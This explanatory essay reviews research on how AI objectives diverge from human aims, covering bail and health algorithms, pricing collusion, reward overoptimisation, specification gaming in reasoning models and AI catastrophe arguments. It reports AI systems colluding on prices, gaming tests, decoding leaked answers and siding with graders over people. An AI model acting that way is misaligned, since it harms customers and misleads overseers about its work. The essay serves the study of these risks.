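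Judges may also have wanted things the algorithm ignored. They might have cared more about violent crime than about missed hearings, or tried to avoid jailing a disproportionate number of Black and Hispanic defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues checked both possibilities and found that ranking defendants by the risk of a missed hearing also reduced every category of crime, and that one version of the ranking reduced racial disparities too. They chose bail because the law defines its purpose narrowly. Sentencing also depends on retribution, deterrence and remorse, so predicting reoffending more accurately would not show that an algorithm sentences better.

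In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) tried to separate judges' mistakes from their preferences. They asked whether any set of preferences, combined with accurate predictions and any extra information, could justify a judge's choices. If none could, the judge must have been predicting badly. At least 20% of the 25 busiest judges failed this test, mainly because they reacted too little to differences in risk. The other judges may have predicted well but had different preferences. The test depends on limiting what judges may care about, for example to a defendant's race and age, because no decision can count as a mistake if a judge may have a separate preference about every detail of a case.

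Both studies describe a system that has since changed. New York reformed its bail rules in 2019, and late that year the city introduced an updated release assessment, which gives each defendant a score from 0 to 25. Its factors and formulas are public, according to the New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Release Assessment* page. Judges receive the assessment's recommendation but don't have to follow it. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the usual arrangement in the United States.

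*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compared the tool's recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended releasing 88% of defendants without bail or supervision. Judges followed this recommendation in 83% of misdemeanour cases, but in only 51% of nonviolent felony cases and 30% of violent felony cases. In violent felony cases, they followed it for 43% of white defendants and 26% of Black defendants. Adjusting for differences in charges, records and other factors reduced this gap from 17 percentage points to 9.

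Goh and colleagues conclude that judges overrate criminal history and unstable housing, both of which the score already includes. They point out that of the people whom the tool recommended for release and judges released, 90% attended every court date. But nobody knows how often the people held on bail would have come back. State law also requires judges to consider some factors that the score omits, including, since 2022, whether the alleged offence caused serious harm. Some of their disagreement with the tool may therefore come from following the law.

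### A health algorithm that predicted costs

The algorithm in the bail study predicted the outcome that mattered under the law, whereas a widely used American health algorithm predicted the cost of patients' care in the coming year as a proxy for how much care they would need. It ranked patients by predicted cost, and hospitals and insurers used it to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), examined the algorithm at a large hospital.

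The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of this group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

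The algorithm did well at its objective, which was to predict cost. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with its manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 84%. The program only ranked people, so unlike the optimisers in the mathematical models, it sacrificed nothing to raise its score. The harm came from using the ranking for a purpose it did not measure. People contributed to the error too, since they had chosen cost as the target, and doctors who reviewed the algorithm's suggestions corrected only a small part of the bias.

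The study is now seven years old. A 2024 rule from the US health department requires many healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in such tools. Newer systems often have objectives closer to what patients want. Microsoft, for example, scored its diagnosis system on whether it named the right disease.

Medicine also provides one of the few large controlled comparisons. A Swedish trial of breast screening randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which an AI system helped decide how many radiologists should read it. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists. This is strong evidence that radiologists and AI together find more cancers, but detection is a proxy for saving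 lives, since some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm.

### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

A shop's pricing program may have exactly the objective its owner wants, which is profit. Customers want low prices, and societies rely on competition between sellers to keep prices low. It is an open question whether pricing programs that learn weaken that competition without anyone telling them to.

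Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had simple reinforcement learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each program kept a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the prices in the previous round. After each round it updated one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the next round),

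where α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on future profit. The programs mostly chose the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tried one at random, less and less often as time went on. They couldn't send messages, and nothing in their instructions mentioned cooperation.

An example with invented figures shows why such programs might stop competing. Two sellers earn $10 a week each at a high price and $6 each at the competitive price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $14 that week. If the rival then cuts its own price for five weeks, the seller that undercut earns 14 + 5 × 6 = $44 over the six weeks, instead of the $60 it would have earned by leaving its price alone. After many such episodes, a program's estimate of the profit from undercutting will be low. If the rival never reacted, undercutting would earn $84 over the six weeks, and the high price would not last.

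The simulated sellers typically earned 70–90% of the extra profit that a monopolist would make above the competitive level. To find out why, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both prices climbed back to about where they had been. The program that cut first usually earned less than it would have without the cut.

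Some economists doubt that this amounts to collusion. Arnoud den Boer and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, studied how the algorithm works and saw no immediate reason for alarm. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, and a shop that changed its price once a day would need almost 1,400 years for 500,000 rounds. The results also depend heavily on the programs' design. John Asker and colleagues (2022) found that prices came much closer to the competitive level when programs used basic knowledge of how demand works to update their estimates for prices they had not charged as well. This makes the high prices look more like a failure to discover that undercutting is profitable than a clever strategy.

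People can also learn to keep prices high without an agreement, so a fair test of pricing algorithms should compare them with human sellers in the same market. Tobias Werner did this in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2021) and found that markets could become less competitive when algorithms replaced people, but the effect depended on the number of sellers and on how experienced the people were.

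German petrol stations provide evidence from real customers, because they must report every price change to the authorities. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Stephanie Assad and colleagues inferred that stations had adopted the software if they suddenly began to change prices more often and react faster. Stations with no nearby competitor did not increase their margins after adoption. Where two stations competed, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did, according to the 2020 version of the study. The increase began about a year after both had adopted.

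One would expect this pattern if the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other. Better forecasts of demand are a less likely explanation, since they should also help a station with no competitors. But the researchers had to infer who used the software, and they could not see how it worked. Prices could also have risen without the programs learning to punish undercutting. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, 2023) shows that a program which quickly matches a slower rival's price makes undercutting pointless, so prices rise even if each seller is only pursuing its own interests.

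Language models learn much faster than the table-based programs, because their training text already covers price wars. Sara Fish and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised in 2025), had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in a similar simulation. It reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small differences in the wording of the instructions changed the prices. Models told to avoid anything that would undermine profitability charged more than models told that lower prices usually mean more sales. A business owner could easily write the first instruction without intending to restrain competition.

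Models that can talk to each other may go further. In 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, told models running competing vending machines in a simulation to do whatever it took to make the most money. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its competitors, and they raised theirs. Few economists would dispute that this was collusion. People use this strategy too, and the model's training data presumably included many accounts of cartels.

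American competition law prohibits rivals from agreeing on prices, but it generally allows each of them to keep prices high after noticing that undercutting doesn't pay. Programs that only track each other's prices seem to be legal, although customers pay as much as they would under an agreement. Enforcement has so far concentrated on easier targets. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, over its use of private data from competing landlords, and the company agreed to settle in November 2025. Coordination in that case came through shared data, so the case shows little about what separate programs learn by themselves.

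### Trading programs

Restraint can also be profitable in financial markets. A trader who knows that a share is worth more than its price gains by buying it, but heavy buying pushes the price up and reveals what the trader knows. If several informed traders all hold back, the price adjusts less and they earn more in total.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that simulated reinforcement learning traders learned to trade less aggressively without communicating. They identified two causes. When prices contained little noise, the programs learned to treat a large price movement as a sign that someone had traded aggressively, and responded by trading aggressively themselves. This works like the price cuts among Calvano's sellers. In noisier markets, a program that traded aggressively would sometimes lose money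 through bad luck, lower its estimate of the strategy's value and never try it again. Because all the programs learned the same way, they shared this excessive caution and profited from it.

The second cause is a mistake about the value of a strategy, but the programs that share this mistake make money from it. Other investors lose in both cases, because prices reveal less about what shares are worth. These results come from simulations and don't show how much of this happens in real markets.

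### Similar systems in a financial crisis

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, has argued for years that AI could make financial crises worse. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) expect private firms' AI to optimise differently from people and to act and react faster. Supervisors would then need their own AI to understand what the firms were doing. They also expect AI to be better than people at finding the best solution for its owner, though that solution may be bad for society.

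They think supervisors' AI will do well at routine work, such as checking for fraud or breaches of banking rules, where data are plentiful and the rules stay fixed. Crises give it little to learn from, because a typical rich country has a systemic financial crisis only about once in 43 years and each one differs in its details. The objective also changes during a crisis. When Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, the Swiss authorities used emergency legislation to push through a rescue. No one could have programmed that aim in advance, because people settled on it during the crisis.

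Supervisors also have a harder search problem. An article on VoxEU, a policy site for economists, points out that a bank trying to get round the rules has to find only one gap, while the supervisor has to watch the whole system. The more the supervisor relies on a program, the more a bank gains by learning what the program fails to detect, which is a form of Goodhart's law in which someone exploits the measure deliberately.

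The last part of the argument is that if firms adopt the same few best models, they will interpret a shock in the same way and sell at the same time. VoxEU predicts calmer markets day to day but worse crises. An invented example shows how both could happen. Ten funds own the same bond. Each fund sells once the price has fallen by a certain limit, and each sale lowers the price by one more percentage point. In one market, the funds' limits are 3%, 6%, 9% and so on up to 30%. In the other, all ten funds use the same model and have a limit of 5%.

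| Initial fall in price | Total fall, limits spread out | Total fall, same limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4% | 3% |
| 5% | 7% | 15% |

When the ten funds share a model, the small shock does less damage because none of them sells, but the larger shock makes them all sell at once. Someone who had seen only small shocks would conclude that the shared model had made the market safer.

In August 2007, several hedge funds that traded using programs simpler than language models lost heavily within days, although the stock market as a whole moved little. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo concluded that one fund had probably sold a large portfolio in a hurry, which hurt others with similar holdings and made them sell as well. Such losses can spread when programs make similar choices, even if people designed their strategies. The same could happen with language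 models, which gave less varied answers than people on puzzles with several correct solutions.

There is less evidence that speed alone causes crises. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then mostly recovered, too quickly for a supervisor to step in. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, found that the fastest trading programs had not started the fall.

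In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), US Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated a classic study of herding, in which each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value and can see what others have bought or sold. Language models relied on their own clue more than human traders did, and copied the crowd less. If that carried over to real trading, AI advice could mean fewer bubbles. However, the models did follow the crowd when copying was the best choice and the researchers guided them to maximise profit. And because each trader had a separate clue, the experiment didn't test what happens when many firms' models receive the same news and read it in the same way, the situation that worries Danielsson and Uthemann.

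## Whether more computing power widens the difference

Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs kept prices high using only a table of estimates. Language models, which use vastly more computation, did much the same. More computing power therefore doesn't always make a machine's choices stranger. To find out when it does, researchers have to keep the task fixed and vary the computation or the resulting ability. Few have done this, and many of the systems they tested are now old.

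### What has been growing

AI systems have improved for three reasons at once: developers have used more computation in training, systems have used more computation on each answer, and better algorithms have achieved more with the same amount of computation.

Sevilla and Roldán (2024) estimated in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* how fast training computation for leading models has grown since 2010. At four times a year, the low end of their estimate, computation grows about a thousandfold in five years.

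Researchers measure progress in algorithms by how much less computation a later model needs to reach the same level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put models that had been given different tests on a single scale. From this, Epoch AI, the research group that published it, estimated that the computation needed falls about sixfold each year. Earlier work on the years up to 2023 had found about threefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated 16-fold to 60-fold by following the model that reached each level with the least computation and including the later stages of training. Over three years, these rates compound to a 27-fold reduction at the lowest, 216-fold at Epoch AI's and 216,000-fold at the highest.

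Gains from algorithms are also hard to separate from gains from computation. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a new design that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and large ones four times as efficient. The larger gain requires both the new design and the larger run, so how much of it to attribute to each depends partly on the method of counting.

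In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, Anthropic has clarified that this total includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

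Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated these totals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If the sixfold figure relied on similar overestimates for recent models, the true rate of algorithmic progress may be higher.

Kaplan's figures also suggest that the recent gains came from reinforcement learning rather than better text prediction. A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it does so. Three successive Claude Sonnet models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Test set-ups varied, so small gaps mean little,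 but o3 had gone through much more reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

Reinforcement learning also taught models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the pace of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, roughly when developers began to focus on such models. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes how some models now keep improving when they use more computation on a task than they ever did in training.

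A developer who shifts effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning is training the system less to imitate people and more to optimise. So two companies with the same computing budget could build systems that differ from people by very different amounts.

### Chess engines of different strength

Chess engines have become far stronger while the game has stayed the same. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) compared engines' moves with those of human players in positions from online games, counting how often they matched. The tests covered Stockfish, a traditional engine, with 15 different limits on how far ahead it could search, and Leela, an open version of AlphaZero, at eight stages of its training.

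They divided the players into nine groups by rating, from 1100 to 1900. The average rating on the website was 1525. The table gives each engine's result for the group it matched best.

| Engine | Matched human moves |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, search depth 1 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, search depth 5 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, search depth 15 | 41.1% |
| Leela, early in training | 26.3% |
| Leela, midway | 37.1% |
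| Leela, strongest version | 46.0% |

The strongest versions of the engines matched people most, the opposite of what we would expect if strength made engines less human. Part of the reason is that good players and good engines both find good moves. Leela and the human players agreed more often when one move was much better than the rest, so many of their disagreements were probably between moves of similar quality.

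The engines did not steadily play more like people as they got stronger. Stockfish became much stronger between search depths 11 and 15, but it matched human moves only half a percentage point more often. McIlroy-Young and colleagues concluded that it was improving in a way largely unrelated to how people improve.

The two strongest engines chose the same move in only 47% of positions, about as often as Leela matched people, so there was no single machine style of chess to compare with human play.

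The researchers then built Maia, which has the same kind of network as Leela but learned from human games to predict the move a person would make. Its predictions were correct up to 52.9% of the time. Adding a short search, the step that makes such engines strong, lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. In this case, more computation per move made the choices less human, though the effect depends on how a program uses the search. A search designed to predict people raised the accuracy of a later system, Allie, slightly, from 55.7% to 55.9%.

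Larger networks also predict people's moves better. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Maia-3. The versions with 5, 23 and 79 million adjustable numbers predicted 55.4%, 56.6% and 57.1% of human moves, respectively. No program could get near 100%, because players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position.

Monroe and colleagues also put their network design into Leela, where it added more than 100 rating points, enough for a player to score about 64% against a former equal. Leela won computer tournaments against Stockfish. The same design improvement made one program more like people and Leela better at beating them because the two programs had different objectives.

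### How far to push a proxy

Winning is all we want from a chess engine, so it can pursue that objective without limit. Language models are mostly trained on proxies for what we want. A common proxy is the score from a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons of answers and then scores new ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) measures what happens as a model is optimised harder for such a score.

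The researchers needed to know the true quality of far more answers than people could judge in a reasonable time, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, used one of these as the proxy, and checked the results against the large model.

The researchers measured how far a language model had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities the model gives to different answers before and after the change. A simple way to move the model is to generate *n* answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. The divergence is then at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand. A hundred times the computation therefore raises this limit only about fourfold.

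For reinforcement learning, the curve they found for the true score is

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*),

where *d* is the square root of the divergence. The constant α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β how soon the proxy's errors drag it down. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, the score changes as follows, counting the starting model as zero.

| Distance *d* | True score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
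| 2 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 0.62 |
| 7.4 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −1.51 |

The proxy score keeps rising, as it did in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's website example. The formula implies that training 2.7 times as far as the best point loses all the gains in the true score, whatever the two constants are.

Larger language models did not over-optimise more. They started out better and gained less from the training, but the gap between proxy and true score was about the same, and the true score peaked at a similar distance from the starting model. The quality of the proxy mattered more, since larger reward models trained on more data gave better true scores. More computing power makes over-optimisation more likely when it is used to search for higher proxy scores, but delays it when it is used to improve the proxy.

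Gao and colleagues used a popular safeguard, penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, but the penalty did not measurably improve the true score at any given distance from that point.

The curve has also fitted results in at least one other setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that learn from people's comparisons without training a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for the true score. The formula fitted the results with half the error of a simpler curve. Smaller models were more prone to crude habits, such as favouring longer answers, so in this respect the weaker systems exploited the proxy more. Correcting for length did not stop the overoptimisation.

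Both tests used a model as the final judge, and its faults may differ from people's. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also identifies a practical gap: earlier work mostly did not examine how far a given amount of human feedback allows a developer to optimise a model. Without that figure, a developer can know the shape of the curve but not where a model is on it.

### Sudden changes

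Over-optimisation is gradual along Gao and colleagues' curve, but behaviour can also change abruptly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave reinforcement learning agents faulty rewards in four simulated tasks. They varied the agents' capability by changing network size, training length, the precision of actions and the accuracy of observations. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward.

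In one task, an agent drives a car that has to join a motorway. The aim is to keep journeys short, but the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks joined the traffic, while those with larger networks stopped on the slip road and stayed there.

In a made-up example with 20 cars, if the car joins the traffic and all 20 slow to 80 kilometres an hour, the average speed is 80. If it waits and the other 19 drive at 90, the average is 85.5, so waiting scores higher even though one driver never gets home. No compromise between joining and waiting scores as well, so a small improvement in the agent's ability to find the better-scoring option changes its behaviour completely.

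Someone who tested only the smaller networks would have thought the reward worked. Pan and colleagues called such jumps phase transitions. Their result is a reason not to extrapolate from weak systems, but it provides little evidence of how often strong ones change suddenly, because the jumps appeared only in some cases and the agents were tiny by current standards.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

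*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), by Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, is the nearest thing to a controlled test on language models. It compares four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers made the second model by giving the first more training, which included reinforcement learning for reasoning. Comparing the models within a pair comes closer to isolating the effect of this training than comparing rival companies' models.

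Each model faced eight tasks that each had an improper way to score well. In one, the model answers customers and should send each a link for rating the conversation. It games the task if it leaves out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones. In another, it has to summarise several articles, one of which is missing, and the scoring program checks only that every summary is present and correctly formatted.

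The trained model gamed the tasks more often in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. For example, a rate of 20% would rise to 26% at the low end and 54% at the high end. The rise was smallest in the pair whose first model had already learned from the written reasoning of other models trained with reinforcement learning. Across the pairs, gaming rose by an average of 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the rest. Much of the reinforcement learning had used coding problems, so the models may have learned the tricks from those.

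Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that some of the increase reflects greater ability. Before the extra training, some models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat, so they looked honest. The trained models also wrote about loopholes more often, but the researchers could not tell whether the models considered loopholes more or only mentioned them more.

Letting a model think for longer had a much weaker effect. All six models tested this way gamed the tasks more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed the tasks at least as often with no reasoning. Extra reasoning can help a model find a loophole or a reason not to use it. More reasoning made Claude less likely to log invalid sales to meet a quota, but made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to.

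### Do more capable models cheat more?

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. According to Rogero, Cursor found that they generally do, except within the GPT family. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tasks models can pass only by cheating, showed the same pattern except among Claude models. SpecBench, which uses long programming projects, gave the opposite result. METR later found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested on its standard set of software tasks.

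These findings could all be right if models cheat mainly when they are stuck. Suppose a weak model can't honestly solve 60% of the tasks in a test and cheats on 20% of those, for an overall rate of 12%. A stronger model is stuck on only 10% of the tasks but cheats on 60% of those, for an overall rate of 6%. The stronger model cheats half as often overall, but three times as often when it is stuck. On a harder test where it was stuck on half the tasks, its overall rate would be 30%.

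Rogero reports some support for this explanation. In one benchmark, models that did not hack the standard tasks sometimes hacked harder versions. If the explanation is right, strong models should also cheat more on a benchmark with impossible tasks than on one with tasks they can solve. It can't explain the exceptions among GPT and Claude models, which probably reflect differences in how companies train them.

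The evidence on how AI systems game their objectives is more consistent than the evidence on how often they do it. The boat in CoastRunners circled a lagoon, while recent models have worked out which test they were taking, found the encrypted answers online and decoded them. The recent hacks need skills that weak systems don't have. Capable agents also often look for another route when one is blocked, so a fix that stopped an older model may not stop a newer one.

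Training can also shift what a model aims at. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested o3 in cases where people's wishes conflicted with the preferences of the program that graded it. As training went on, the model's choices increasingly matched the grader's preferences. Differences between companies can't explain this change, because it happened within one model.

### A wrong aim or no aim

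A system that reliably pursues a loophole is still optimising something. More capable systems could also fail by doing different things each time, with no consistent aim. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure dominates by splitting error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose a town needs 10 buses, and a planner asks each of three models four times how many to buy.

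| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 6, 6, 14, 14 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| 10, 14, 14, 18 | 16 | 8 | 24 | 33% |

The model that always answers 14 errs consistently towards a bigger fleet, as a system with that goal would. The errors of the model that alternates between 6 and 14 are just as large on average, but they don't favour a bigger or smaller fleet. Hägele and colleagues call the quantity in the last column error-incoherence.

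Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 models each question repeatedly, usually at least 30 times. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and safety. In every set of questions, a larger share of the models' error came from variance when they reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Models tend to reason longer on hard questions, which could explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers split the answers to each question into those with longer and shorter reasoning than usual. The answers with longer reasoning were still much more incoherent, although about as accurate.

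Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and somewhat less coherent errors on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a simple optimisation program step by step. Larger networks made smaller errors overall, but bias fell faster than variance, meaning that greater size improved their grasp of the goal faster than their consistency in pursuing it.

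The share of a model's error that comes from variance can rise while its behaviour improves. If bias² falls from 90 to 4 and variance falls from 10 to 6, total error falls by nine tenths, but the share from variance rises from 10% to 60%.

More computation can also reduce incoherence. If the planner averages several independent answers, the variance is divided by the number of answers, while the bias stays the same. With four answers at a time, the model that alternates between 6 and 14 would have a variance of 4, but the model that always answers 14 would still be wrong by 4. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the fall in variance with groups of up to 32 answers. A larger reasoning budget also reduced incoherence slightly in all models but Claude Sonnet 4. These remedies suit questions better than actions, because averaging can't restore a file that an agent has deleted.

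Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that advanced AI will cause something like industrial accidents more often than it will consistently pursue a wrong goal. That is plausible for tasks with a sound objective, and they say that none of the tasks they measured had a meaningful flaw in its objective. They worry that where the objective is flawed, the bias caused by the flaw will come to dominate as models improve.

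The study's programming measure counts an error whenever a model's code fails a test, so an agent that cheated to pass every test would have no errors. The study measures only how well models pursue the objective they have, so it doesn't contradict the evidence on reward hacking.

### Which differences grow

More computing power mostly brings a system closer to its objective, which reduces the differences that come from weakness. Stronger engines stop making moves that no good player would consider, larger Maia models imitate people more closely, and larger language models make fewer errors. But differences caused by what the objective leaves out can grow. Optimising a fixed proxy harder eventually lowers the true score, reinforcement learning for reasoning has led models to game tasks more, and the methods of cheating have become more elaborate. On long tasks, the remaining errors are also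 less consistent from one attempt to the next.

Whether stronger models cheat more often depends so much on the test and the developer that there is no general answer. Developers also improve reward models and make tasks harder to game, which tends to reduce cheating.

There is almost no evidence outside chess on whether more computing power widens the difference between how AI and people choose among equally good alternatives. Wang, Insulla and Montanari varied how long models reasoned about puzzles and found no consistent effect, but nobody seems to have given such puzzles to versions of one model that differ only in the computation used to train them. Huh and colleagues found that better models represent the world more similarly, which suggests that models would come to agree with one another but doesn't show whether they would agree with people.

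## Whether the difference could lead to catastrophe

Optimising a flawed objective hard enough can leave people worse off than before. Some researchers fear that a far more capable system could do this on a scale from which humanity would never recover. Their argument has five premises:

1. Future AI systems will be far better optimisers than people.
2. Their objectives will omit things that people value.
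3. The options they find will include extreme ones that sacrifice whatever the objective omits.
4. People will not notice or correct this in time.
5. The systems will have enough power to make the result irreversible.

The argument is older than today's language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 essay that human minds are a tiny part of the range of possible minds, so nobody should assume that an AI would share human aims. Nick Bostrom developed the case in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) retells one of the book's thought experiments, in which a machine has the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. It makes them but can never be completely certain of its count, so it keeps checking and eventually turns the solar system into counting equipment. The third premise comes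 largely from the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out a related argument in six premises and estimates how likely each is if the earlier ones hold. Together, these estimates gave about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10% in 2022. Each uncertain premise lowers the overall probability. If each of the five premises above is 80% likely, given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe by this route is about 33%, and if each is 50% likely, it is about 3%.

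### How much better machines could be

Carlsmith's case for the first premise starts from the limits of the brain that Griffiths described. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run two billion cycles in that time. A brain must fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, but a supercomputer can fill a warehouse.

Machines could think much faster than people, but this does not show that they would be much better at getting what they aim for. Some writers argue that people control the fate of chimpanzees because people are more intelligent, and that more intelligent machines could therefore control the fate of people. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Very capable systems can also have strange weaknesses. Amateurs beat the Go program KataGo by surrounding a ring of its stones.

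Even so, the first premise looks stronger than it did a few years ago. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Their combined forecast was that AI would need 22 years to be able to prove theorems worthy of today's top mathematics journals. Only three years later, in October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written, computer-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that almost certainly meets that standard.

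### Whether the systems would be maximisers

A system can be very capable without maximising any single objective. According to AI Frontiers, the classic argument connected capability with danger through two ideas. One is orthogonality, the claim that a system's intelligence doesn't determine its goals, so a very intelligent system could have terrible ones. The other is instrumental convergence, the claim that some steps, such as gathering resources or avoiding shutdown, help with almost any goal.

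AI Frontiers objects that language models don't fit this picture. They learned by imitating human text, and in conversation they mostly seem to have vaguely human goals. They also became much better at reasoning without becoming maximisers of any kind. It is hard to imagine a current model using up the world's resources to keep recounting the same pile of paperclips.

The same essay warns that this may not last. Reasoning models go through a second stage of training that rewards correct answers, which is closer to how AlphaZero learned chess than to imitation. The essay includes no experiment to test this argument, but some later results support it. In all four pairs of models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared, the one with more reinforcement learning gamed its tasks more. However, Hägele and colleagues expect advanced systems to fail more often through incoherence than by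 pursuing a wrong goal.

The objection is strong against the paperclip story, which needs a system that never stops maximising, but weaker against loopholes in general. A coding agent that tampers with a test to pass it isn't maximising anything, because it stops once the test passes. But a system with no reason to continue is also much less likely to turn a local harm into a global one. How much protection this gives will depend on how far developers move from training systems to imitate people towards rewarding them for results.

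### What happens to the things an objective omits

*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) describes a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

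The word "often" in Russell's claim matters because the theorems about incomplete objectives prove a version of the claim only for things that compete with the objective for resources. A program that minimises a delivery firm's delivery times will cut drivers' breaks to zero, because every minute of rest delays a parcel, but it has no reason to repaint the vans, because their colour doesn't affect delivery times.

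*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, questions whether the claim holds when a system needs only a plausible value for its objective, not an unusually high one. If the firm asks only for delivery within 24 hours, and rested drivers manage that 99% of the time, the program could leave the breaks alone. But if it maximises the chance of meeting the deadline, and cutting the breaks would raise that chance to 99.9%, it again cuts them to zero. Bostrom's paperclip machine has the same fault, because it has a modest target but maximises its certainty of having reached it.

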